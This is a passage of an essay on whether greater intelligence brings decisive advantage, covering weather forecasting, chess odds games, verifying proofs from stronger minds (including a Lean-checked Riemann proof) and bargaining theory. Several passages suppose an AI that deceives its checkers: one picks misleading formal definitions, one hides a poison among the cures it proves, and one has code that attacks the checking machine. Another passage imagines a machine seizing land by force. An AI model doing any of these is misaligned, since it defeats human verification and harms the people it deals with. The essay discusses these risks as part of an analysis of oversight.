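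François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in learning, thinks that intelligence itself has such a limit. In a quote published by Asia Times, he compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", where improvements eventually become marginal, rather than to making a tower taller. He accepts that people are not quite at the limit and that machines have other advantages, such as speed. There is probably a best possible use of any given information, but it is much less certain that people are already close to it. Chess masters before computers could not have known how far they were from perfect play, and the distance turned out to be large.

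### The limits of forecasting

Weather forecasts face a different limit, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast that starts with error *E*₀ stays useful for

*t* = *d* × log₂(*E*max / *E*₀),

where *E*max is the error at which the forecast is no better than a guess. If errors double every two days, data a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days. A thousandfold improvement in the data buys a fixed number of days, however long the forecast already was.

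Forecasts of real weather gain even less. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, explain why small errors grow faster than large ones. A high-pressure system thousands of kilometres across lasts for days, but a cloud changes within minutes or hours. If a forecaster measures the pressure systems perfectly but gets the clouds slightly wrong, the error in the clouds grows quickly and then spreads to the larger systems. Each further halving of the starting error therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. Brisch and Kantz took results for an American weather model from another team's published chart and fitted a formula to them. The table compares that formula with steady doubling of the error.

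| Starting error, as a share of the maximum | Errors double every two days | Brisch and Kantz's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 days | 12.2 days |
| 1% | 13.3 days | 15.0 days |
| 0.1% | 19.9 days | 15.7 days |
| 0.01% | 26.6 days | 15.8 days |

Making the data a thousand times better, as between the first row and the last, adds 20 days to the forecast under steady doubling but less than 4 under the formula. Even perfect data would not extend the forecast beyond about 16 days.

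That limit may be too low. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting data of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the actual weather of 2020. The adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less error after ten days and some skill for more than 30. But they could find these adjustments only because they already knew the outcome, and it is not known whether a forecaster could find them in advance. The same adjustments reduced errors in a second AI model by at most 21 per cent, so part of the gain came from correcting GraphCast's faults. GraphCast also works on a coarse grid that leaves out the clouds and storms whose fast-growing errors are thought to cause the limit.

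A more intelligent forecaster could still do better by building more accurate instruments or finding patterns others have missed. It might also find a way to manage without the forecast, just as a farmer who can't predict next month's rain can dig a reservoir.

### Chess with fewer pieces

In a conflict, the more intelligent side may have fewer resources, and chess offers a way to measure how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. In an "odds" game, a strong program starts without one of its pieces. Several people working independently of the main Leela Chess Zero project have trained special versions of that program for these games. Ordinary programs are poorly suited to them because they choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly, and perfect replies would win the game for the opponent.

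In November 2025, players at a Jerusalem chess club played 31 games against the chess program Leela, starting each game with an extra rook. They had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds a move, and the organizers offered prize money. Leela moved at the speed of fast chess and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something. In each game it lost, its opponent played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another chess program.

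Grandmasters also do badly when time is short. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for only a knight, and the organizers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in a row. Several grandmasters and many other masters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, with a total score of 20–14.

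Time to think makes a large difference. At rook odds, Leela performed about 600 rating points worse in the long games in Jerusalem than in fast games against top grandmasters. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the odds project, estimates that with long time limits a player rated about 2,400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight.

These figures can be used to express "a thousand times better" in chess material. Leela's normal strength is close to that of Stockfish, whose rating is around 3,650, or 1,250 points above the player who breaks even against Leela with an extra rook. At equal material, a lead of that size means odds of about 1,300 to 1. The comparison is rough, because programs and people have separate rating lists, but it suggests that a thousandfold advantage in winning odds is worth about one rook against a master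 with time to think. By the usual values of the pieces, a rook is 5 of the 39 points each side starts with, or about an eighth.

Skill can't make up for every handicap. In chess, a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, so the best possible result is a draw. A clever army with too few soldiers would recruit more, find allies or refuse to fight, but chess doesn't allow the handicapped side to do any of these.

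### Returns to intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think that outside games even small advantages can lead to dominance. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, who overwhelmed peoples with the same brains as their own. A small advantage can grow through repetition. A gambler who wins 51 per cent of even bets has little better than an even chance of being ahead after 100 bets, but a 98 per cent chance after 10,000. It can also grow through reinvestment. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 20 per cent in each round of investment while the other grows by 10 per cent, the first will be a thousand times larger than the second after about 80 rounds. That takes a lifetime if the rounds are yearly, but about a year and a half if they are weekly.

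Both examples depend on conditions that often don't hold. The gambler must be able to keep betting, and the company needs a market large enough to grow into and a rival that doesn't copy its methods. The conquistadors also had steel, horses and thousands of local allies, and their diseases killed much of the population. Their victory supports the claim that a modest lead can be decisive, but we can learn little from it about how much of the lead has to be intelligence.

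In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. The term comes from economics, where, for example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five things that can limit the benefit of intelligence in the same way: the speed of the outside world, the available data, the predictability of complex systems, what people and laws permit, and what physics allows. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test, so cleverer physicists might mostly help by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

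He nevertheless expects high returns in biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, and that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people make them repeatedly, often with little money, and that many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Some of that delay was unavoidable, though, because experiments did not confirm CRISPR's immune function until 2007.

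The waiting-time formula gives a limit on how soon a discovery can help anyone. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, seven of them for trials in people. A researcher a thousand times faster would finish the first drug in just over seven years, only 1.7 times sooner. But the same researcher could design hundreds of drugs in the time a person takes to design one, and if hospitals had enough patients and money to test them side by side, many cures could arrive together.

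## What a less intelligent mind can predict, understand and check

If a machine designed hundreds of drugs at once, people would still have to decide which to trust. Some forecasters doubt that we could, because they think a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to us. "Incomprehensible" can mean that we couldn't predict what it would do, that we couldn't understand how its plans work, or that we couldn't check whether they had worked. People often have one of these abilities without the others. Someone locked out of their house may not know which tool the locksmith will choose or how it moves the pins, but they can see whether the door is open.

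### Predicting a better player

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, faced the problem of prediction when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he submitted something similar and the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that science fiction authors had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine a world with superhuman minds.

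Yudkowsky turned this into an argument, which Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates with Deep Blue. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as it did. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all its moves.

The argument assumes that anyone who knows the right action can perform it. That is true in chess, but a tennis fan may predict where a champion will serve and still be unable to hit the ball there. The argument also assumes that the predictor has no help from machines. A programmer can find out a chess program's next move by running a second copy, though then the copy does the predicting. A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle* points out that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper, though far too slowly for the prediction to be useful.

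Someone who can't predict what a person will do at each step may still be able to predict the result. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* compares Garry Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict either one's moves, and for both he would guess whichever move looks best to him. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn, but can predict that the car will get there.

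Arbital explains the difference with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's moves. Suppose you are always 90 per cent sure that Deep Blue will play a move you consider sound, and you leave 10 per cent for moves that look like blunders. RandomBlue has only a 1.5 per cent chance of playing 40 moves without an apparent blunder, so you would expect it to lose to any decent player. When Deep Blue plays a move that looks like a blunder, you should conclude that it has found something you missed. You would therefore expect Deep Blue to win, even though your forecast for any single move is the same for both programs.

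Unpredictable steps towards a predictable result don't prove intelligence. As one reader objected, we can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20 °C without predicting when the heating will come on. But we fail to predict the heating only because we don't know the weather, whereas we can see the whole chessboard and still fail to predict Deep Blue's moves.

We also have to know the goal to predict the result. The visitor expects to reach the airport because the friend has agreed to go there, and a kidnapper who drove equally well would take the visitor somewhere else. Arbital suggests that we could recognize some intermediate steps even without knowing the goal, since almost any builder of machines needs to move energy around efficiently, but this is much less useful than knowing the goal.

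Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, connects the unpredictability of AI with Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out any method that can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a particular way, such as producing a certain output. Engineers can still often prove how one particular program will behave. The theorem also applies just as much to programs far less intelligent than we are.

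### Options outside the search

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable if we can't keep all its possible strategies in mind. For a novice, a chess program is uncontainable on the board, but the novice can be sure that it won't knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, even the best program is containable, because people can play perfectly too. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the program is confined to the game. If it found a way onto the internet, it could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. An uncontainable agent needn't be smarter than we are, because a program can surprise us just by searching where people rarely look.

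A stronger kind of uncontainability arises when the agent relies on facts that we don't know. The essay *strong uncontainability* describes someone in the tenth century guessing how people a thousand years later will cool their houses. They might suggest moving somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. They wouldn't think of an air conditioner, which compresses a gas so that it gives off heat outdoors, then lets it expand so that it absorbs heat indoors. Even with an exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity drives a motor.

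How often an AI could surprise us like this depends on how much we have left to discover. The essay suggests that human psychology probably has many unknown weaknesses, but that chemists can be confident no mind, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. It also challenges the assumption that we are the first generation to have found the true laws of the universe.

The air conditioner is a better example of something people couldn't foresee than of something they couldn't understand. People in the tenth century knew less than people today, but they were about as intelligent. A visitor from that time would feel the cold air at once and could probably learn how the machine works in a few weeks. So people can fail to foresee a strategy and still understand it afterwards.

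### Ants giving orders to people

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a weaker side that can't understand the options even afterwards. Aligning an AI means getting it to do what people want. Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned people in the same way, so that people sincerely do what the ants want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. He then tries seven versions of this arrangement.

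| What the people may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never develop medicine, and disease destroys the colonies |
| Anything that earns them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies to kill them |
| Study the world in their spare time, but act only as before | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do not treat it |
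| Study the world and tell the ants what they learn | They can explain where food is, but not what an infection is |
| Act on their science, but only in ways that ants recognize | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal drug |
| Anything that leaves the ants and their hills unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what people understand | A council debates whether ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light |

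Conitzer finds none of these completely satisfactory. If the people keep to what ants understand, they can't use the knowledge that would save the colonies, but using it leaves the ants little say in what happens. The council's question may not have an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature.

In the fourth version, the ants die because nobody could ever explain infection to them. People, however, do understand infection. If an AI could explain its discoveries to us as well as a doctor can explain a fungus, we could approve the treatment, and Conitzer accepts that we could then usefully take part in decisions. But he doubts that we can understand everything important, and his evidence is quantum physics, which physicists still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century.

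### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that some things are. In his terms, a mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. He applied this to the connection between the brain and consciousness:

1. Every kind of mind has its own ways of forming concepts, and these leave some concepts out of reach, as the concept of an electron is out of reach for a rat.
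2. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness.
3. People can look for that property by introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and studying the brain leads only to concepts of more physical structure.

If McGinn is right, people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness, though another kind of mind might find the answer easy.

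The physicist David Deutsch took the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind can understand. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. Brains obey the laws of physics, so thinking is a computation that such a computer could carry out.
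3. People are universal too, since they can follow any program and can create new explanations.
4. Other minds can therefore surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can use computers to get more of both.

The idea of a universal computer comes from Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a simple machine that can run any program. His machine has unlimited tape and time, so the fact that it is universal doesn't show how much it could do in a day. A 1980s home computer with enough disks could run Kimi K2.6, the model with a trillion parameters, but at 500 additions or multiplications a second, it would need about four years for each token. If people would need 10,000 years of study to understand a treatment proposed by an AI, today's patients are in much the same position as the ants.

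People can also follow a program without understanding what it does, like the people who slowly compute an excellent answer in a language none of them speaks. *strong uncontainability* sets this kind of simulation aside as trivial. More paper gives a person more storage, but it doesn't let them hold more in mind at once, which they may need to do to see how the parts of an explanation fit together.

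Vinge asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" at very high speed would add up to any human insight. It seems unlikely. Deutsch must therefore claim that people crossed a threshold that dogs did not, beyond which only speed and memory matter. He may be right, but Turing's result can't show this, since a dog's brain obeys the laws of physics too. Deutsch also argues that believing in things we could never explain is like believing in the supernatural. That seems too strong, because an explanation could be natural and still too long or intricate for a human to understand.

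McGinn's third premise is doubtful as well. Nobody perceives curved space-time or finds it by introspection, yet physicists formed the concept. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply to McGinn that people might be unable to represent a true theory at all, or might have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. Quantum physics seems to be an example of the second limit, since physicists find it bizarre but use it to predict some measurements to more than ten digits. Conitzer's example is therefore good evidence that some true theories will always feel strange to us, but only weak evidence that there are theories we could never have.

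### Why checking can be easier than finding

People who can't understand a solution may still be able to check it. The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. If you try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, you find the first factor at the 169th attempt. If someone tells you the primes are 1,009 and 1,013, you can check the product with one multiplication. The difference in effort between finding the factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number with computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, and any laptop can check their answer in less than a millisecond. C-test ONE relied on a similar difference, since the small model that certified its items could follow rules it would never have discovered.

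Not every claim is so easy to check. Suppose someone shows you two maps, each of 30 towns with roads between some of them, and claims that however you rename the towns on one, its roads will never match those on the other. A single renaming that worked would disprove the claim, but to confirm it you would apparently have to try all of the roughly 2.7 × 10³² ways to rename 30 towns.

Computer scientists found a way around this in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power, without trusting it. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised one for problems like that of the maps. Each round has three steps:

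1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two maps.
2. The verifier renames the towns on that map at random, redraws it and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover answers which of the two maps it came from.

If the maps differ, the new drawing matches only one of them, and the prover can always work out which. If they are the same, the drawing is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. A prover that makes a false claim therefore passes *k* rounds with probability (1/2)^*k*. For 20 rounds, that is one chance in 1,048,576.

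The prover's intelligence doesn't affect this figure. A machine a million times smarter than the verifier would have the same chance of getting the false claim accepted, because the drawing doesn't reveal how the coin landed. It would do better if it could learn the result some other way, so the verifier has to keep the toss secret and make it truly random.

Building on work by several others, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every question a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Here "moderate" means that the memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. One such question is which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Through such a proof, a beginner could become practically certain that the first player has a winning strategy, without being able to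 follow that strategy.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which its value is 0) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others are complex numbers with real part ½.

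The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for 40 hours a week would need almost 23 years to finish it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer checks every step of a formal proof like this one down to the basic rules of logic. If one line establishes that A implies B, and another establishes A, a later line may conclude B. Checking these steps doesn't require understanding where the argument is going. Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Its formal proof has 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of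 human work. At that rate, 17 million lines would have taken 680 years of human work.

Computers checked the Riemann proof within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that one checker written independently of Lean accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on a large machine, and another took just over three minutes. He also found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

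The following day, the maintainers of Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two programs had confirmed that the theorem in the proof is exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, assuming set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

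Using several checkers matters because programmers have found one bug in Lean that undermined its reliability, and a sufficiently clever prover might exploit another. AI-written code could also attack the computer that compiles it. The communities therefore checked an exported file that contained the proof's steps and couldn't run any code.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the result at the University of Waterloo. He also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, had posted on 25 November. Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help run their checks. Claude Code uses models from the same family as the prover, but the checkers are ordinary programs, and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the work.

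Understanding took longer than checking. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages, but it still depended on thirteen statements that he had not proved outright. Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they had a complete proof that a person could reasonably read. The shorter version is a sign that this may change. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about five weeks, but someone could read every line without understanding why the argument works.

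### What a check leaves open

A checker can confirm only the claim that someone wrote down, which may differ from the one they meant. Kevin Buzzard gave an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the Riemann proof appeared. A two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers.

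The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually safe case. Its formal statement is one line long and uses definitions that experts had examined carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis sixteen months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

Other statements are much harder to inspect. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against honest mistakes, since a garbled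 statement is usually false and so has no proof. But it is much less reassuring if the prover is deceptive, because a deceptive prover could choose definitions that make the statement easy to prove.

Sometimes the claim that was checked is not the paper's main theorem. Buzzard looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state that theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code might have assumed so.

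The statement also has to express what people care about, and nobody can yet write "this drug is safe" in Lean. A company might prove that a molecule binds to a certain protein in a computer model, but the proof wouldn't cover anything missing from the model, such as the patient's liver. People have to weigh evidence and arguments for such questions, so researchers test whether weaker judges can catch a stronger model's lies. Conitzer's ants would be even worse off. They could demand proof that people had killed every anteater near the colony, but people who farmed anteaters could still provide it.

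Even a correct answer to the right question does not show what the prover left out. If a navigation program offers a 12-kilometre route, you can check on a map that the roads connect without finding out whether a 9-kilometre route exists. An auditor can confirm that a manager approved every payment in a ledger without learning of a payment that nobody entered. An AI that had discovered five cures and a new poison could prove that the cures work and never mention the poison. People can demand proof of a stronger claim, such as that no shorter route exists, but only if they have thought of what might be missing.

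## Negotiation between unequal minds

People who worry about superintelligent AI sometimes hope that it would trade with us instead of harming us. A common reply is that "we don't trade with ants", because we are so much cleverer and stronger than they are that we can take whatever we want from them. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks this gets the reason wrong. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as clearing pipes, cleaning the outside of tall buildings, keeping pests off crops and checking for smoke inside walls. We can't get most of these services by force, because force can do little to an ant except kill it.

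Grace estimated what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, which costs about $3 if it is sugar. A colony of meat ants can carry off roughly 70 grams of a carcass in a day, and she guesses that fewer crumbs than that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. At $5 a day, the colony would be much cheaper than a human cleaner at $35 an hour. Even a deal in which the ants left the kitchen in return for a plate of honey in the garden would benefit both sides. In her view, we don't make these deals because ants, unlike AI, can't talk with us, so we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it.

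Some of her readers replied that even with a perfect translator, people couldn't hire a colony to clean, because ants can't plan a task that they didn't evolve to do. Grace had allowed for some of this, noting that ants may also lack the concepts and the memory to keep a promise. People have both, and although we might not share all of a superintelligence's concepts, trade doesn't require that, since a customer can buy a phone without understanding how its chip works.

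Dogs are a harder case for Grace because they show that being able to communicate is not enough to make the stronger side negotiate. They understand instructions and rewards, yet we hardly ever bargain with them. We train them, and over thousands of years we have bred wolves into animals that want to please us. One reader added that when people could not make the Syrian wild ass cooperate, they used horses instead, and the wild ass is now extinct.

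### What a bargain requires

For two parties to bargain, each must have something the other wants, and both must be able to communicate and keep an agreement. Bargaining also requires that neither side have an easier way to get what the other is offering, whether by taking it or making a substitute.

| Weaker party | What it can offer | Can it communicate and keep agreements? | Does the stronger party have a cheaper way? |
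|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | Cleaning, pest control | No | Not for some tasks |
| Trees | Fruit, shade, timber | No | Yes, people pick the fruit and fell the tree |
| Dogs | Herding, guarding, company | To some extent | Yes, people train and breed them |
| People dealing with a future AI | Work, land, power stations, legal permission | Yes | It depends on the AI |

A tree is usually worth much more to us than an ant, but it is in a weaker bargaining position, because an axe is all we need to get the timber. An orchard owner gives apple trees water and fertilizer and gets apples in return, but this isn't a bargain, because the tree can't refuse and the owner can replace it with a better variety at any time.

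The main worry for people dealing with AI is that it could get what they offer more efficiently without them. One of Grace's readers argued that a superintelligence could build machines to do anything a person can do while using fewer resources than the person needs. Economists' standard reply to such fears is comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can make 100 chips or 50 meals an hour, and a person can make 1 chip or 10 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 2 chips for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. If they trade at one chip per meal, both gain.

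This is correct as long as the person keeps the resources they live and work on. If the same land and energy could run a second machine, they would yield 50 meals an hour instead of 10, and the AI would gain more by taking them than by trading. Comparative advantage shows that trade between very unequal parties can benefit both, but not that the stronger party will choose to trade. That depends on what the AI wants, and on whether laws or other powerful parties can stop it from taking the person's resources.

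### How outside options decide the split

If two parties do bargain, they have to divide what they gain by agreeing. The mathematician John Nash published the best-known rule for this in 1950. He required that the division waste nothing and treat two parties in identical positions alike. It also had to stay the same if someone ruled out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway, or changed the scale used for either party's satisfaction. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions. The parties should choose the deal that maximizes

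(*x* − *a*) × (*y* − *b*),

where *x* and *y* are what the two parties get from the deal, and *a* and *b* are their outside options, meaning what each would get without an agreement. If they are dividing a sum of money *S*, and each values money in proportion to the amount, then each gets its outside option plus half of what is left:

*x* = *a* + (*S* − *a* − *b*)/2.

Suppose a machine and a landowner could earn $100 a day by putting the machine's solar panels on the landowner's field.

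| Machine's outside option | Landowner's outside option | Machine gets | Landowner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| $60 | $0 | $80 | $20 |
| $60 | $30 | $65 | $35 |
| $0 | $60 | $20 | $80 |
| $96 | $0 | $98 | $2 |

Intelligence does not appear in the formula. If the landowner could rent the field to a farmer for $60 and the machine has nowhere else to put its panels, the machine gets $20, no matter how intelligent it is. The formula also does not require comparing the two parties' satisfaction. Nash needed only an interval scale for each party, so a machine that enjoyed every dollar a thousand times as intensely as the landowner would get no more money.

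In the last row, the machine can seize the field and hold it by force for $4 a day, so its outside option is $96. The landowner then gets $2, half of what the machine saves by not fighting. In a similar case, one of Grace's readers imagined ants that know poisoning them would cost $20 and offer to leave the house for $1. Another reader expected the homeowner to reject this as extortion. A country would probably react the same way to people who entered without permission and offered to leave for $1,000 because removing them would cost $20,000. Nash's rule assumes that both sides will accept any deal that leaves them better off, but people often refuse such deals when they feel cheated or threatened.

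Nash's rule also leaves out the haggling. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a negotiation in which two parties take turns making offers and every round of delay makes the deal worth less to them. If a round of delay leaves the first proposer with a fraction *p* of the deal's value and the other party with a fraction *q*, the first proposer gets a share of

(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

When both fractions are 0.9, the first proposer gets 53 per cent. If the other party is impatient, with a fraction of 0.4, the first proposer gets 94 per cent. If the two fractions are swapped, the first proposer gets 16 per cent. A machine that thinks very fast might be the less patient side. If it could do a year's work in the day it spends waiting for an answer, it might lose more from the delay than a person would.

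### Where intelligence enters

Intelligence is not a factor in these results partly because the models assume that both parties know each other's positions and reason perfectly, unlike parties in real negotiations.

Suppose a seller would accept any price above $40 and a buyer would pay up to $100. If both know these limits, Nash's rule gives a price of $70. Now suppose the buyer works out the seller's limit and convinces the seller that the buyer can't pay more than $50. The rule then gives a price of $45, so knowing more than the seller has saved the buyer $25.

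Foresight can matter even more, because a party can use it before the talks begin. In the solar example, a machine with no other site gets $50. If it plans ahead and finds a second site where it could earn $60, it gets $80 by the same rule. Foresight also helps a party judge what the deal is worth. A landowner may be pleased to sell a field for $10,000, not knowing that the buyer has discovered lithium underneath.

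A cleverer party also has an advantage when the terms are complicated. A contract with ten clauses, each with three possible versions, can take 59,049 forms. A party that can evaluate them all may find one that is better for both sides. It may also find one in which each clause looks harmless on its own, but three of them become expensive for the other side when they apply at once.

The weaker side can protect itself to some extent by insisting on a simple contract or asking several competing parties for offers. It can also divide the goods and let the machine choose, as children do when they share a cake. A person who makes two piles that she values equally gets half the value by her own estimate, however intelligent the machine is. This doesn't help if her estimate is wrong, as with the lithium.

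### How much larger a machine must be to win

In a direct contest, the weaker side can sometimes protect itself by being unpredictable. In the game of odds and evens, two players each show 0 or 1 at the same time. One wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they differ. Someone who tosses a coin for each move will win half the rounds on average against any opponent. But a player with limited memory who can't toss a coin during the game must eventually start repeating a pattern that a better player could learn.

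*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath 1991), a working paper published in a journal in 1993, is about how much better that player has to be. Its players are finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. A machine's current state determines its next move, and the opponent's move then determines its next state. Each side chooses a machine, possibly at random, and the two machines play each other forever.

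Ben-Porath proved that in any repeated zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a larger machine gains almost nothing unless it is exponentially larger. If the smaller machine has *n* states, a machine with *n*² or even *n*¹⁰⁰ states has an advantage that shrinks to nothing as *n* grows. The smaller side can defend itself by choosing *n* moves at random before the game and repeating them in order. The larger machine can't exploit this pattern unless it has enough states to remember most of it. An exponentially larger machine can work out how its opponent behaves and then play the best reply in every round.

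*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proved that a machine with somewhat more than 2ⁿ states can beat every *n*-state machine at odds and evens in all but a finite number of rounds, and that no machine with far fewer than 2ⁿ states can. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) showed that a machine with about 1.999ⁿ states already wins nearly every round, so there is no sudden jump at 2ⁿ. The paper also used a limit on what smaller machines can achieve, which the table applies to an opponent with 1,000 states. The percentages are approximate because the limit strictly holds only as machines become very large.

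| States in the larger machine | Memory in bits | Most rounds it could win |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 58% |
| 2¹⁸⁹ | 189 | 75% |
| 2⁵³¹ | 531 | 90% |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 | Nearly all |

A machine with a thousand times as many states as its opponent could therefore win at most about 58 per cent of the rounds. This limit depends on measuring size in states. A memory of 1,000 bits can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states, yet it is only 125 bytes, about enough for a text message. The machine with 1,000 states needs 10 bits to keep track of its place, so the winner's exponential advantage in states takes only about a hundred times as much memory. Someone with a pencil could write down the opponent's first 1,000 moves and copy them from then on. The theorem therefore offers little protection against a real computer, and a player would be much better protected by tossing a coin throughout the game.

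Ben-Porath also measured only how complicated a strategy is to carry out, not how hard it is to choose one, and intelligence may help most with choosing. And most negotiations are not zero-sum. Ben-Porath found that when two players can gain by cooperating, each can still hold out for what it could secure against a hostile opponent, unless the other player is exponentially larger. That guaranteed minimum works much like an outside option.

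### Cognitive ability in human negotiation

*On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that cognitive ability predicted negotiation outcomes, as did emotional intelligence and many personality traits. Some of the links were stronger in field data than in the laboratory. The paper rejected the long-standing consensus that differences between individuals hardly affect how negotiations turn out. But *Individual differences in negotiation* (Elfenbein, 2021) still described the evidence that such differences matter as "relatively weak", given how important people expect them to be.

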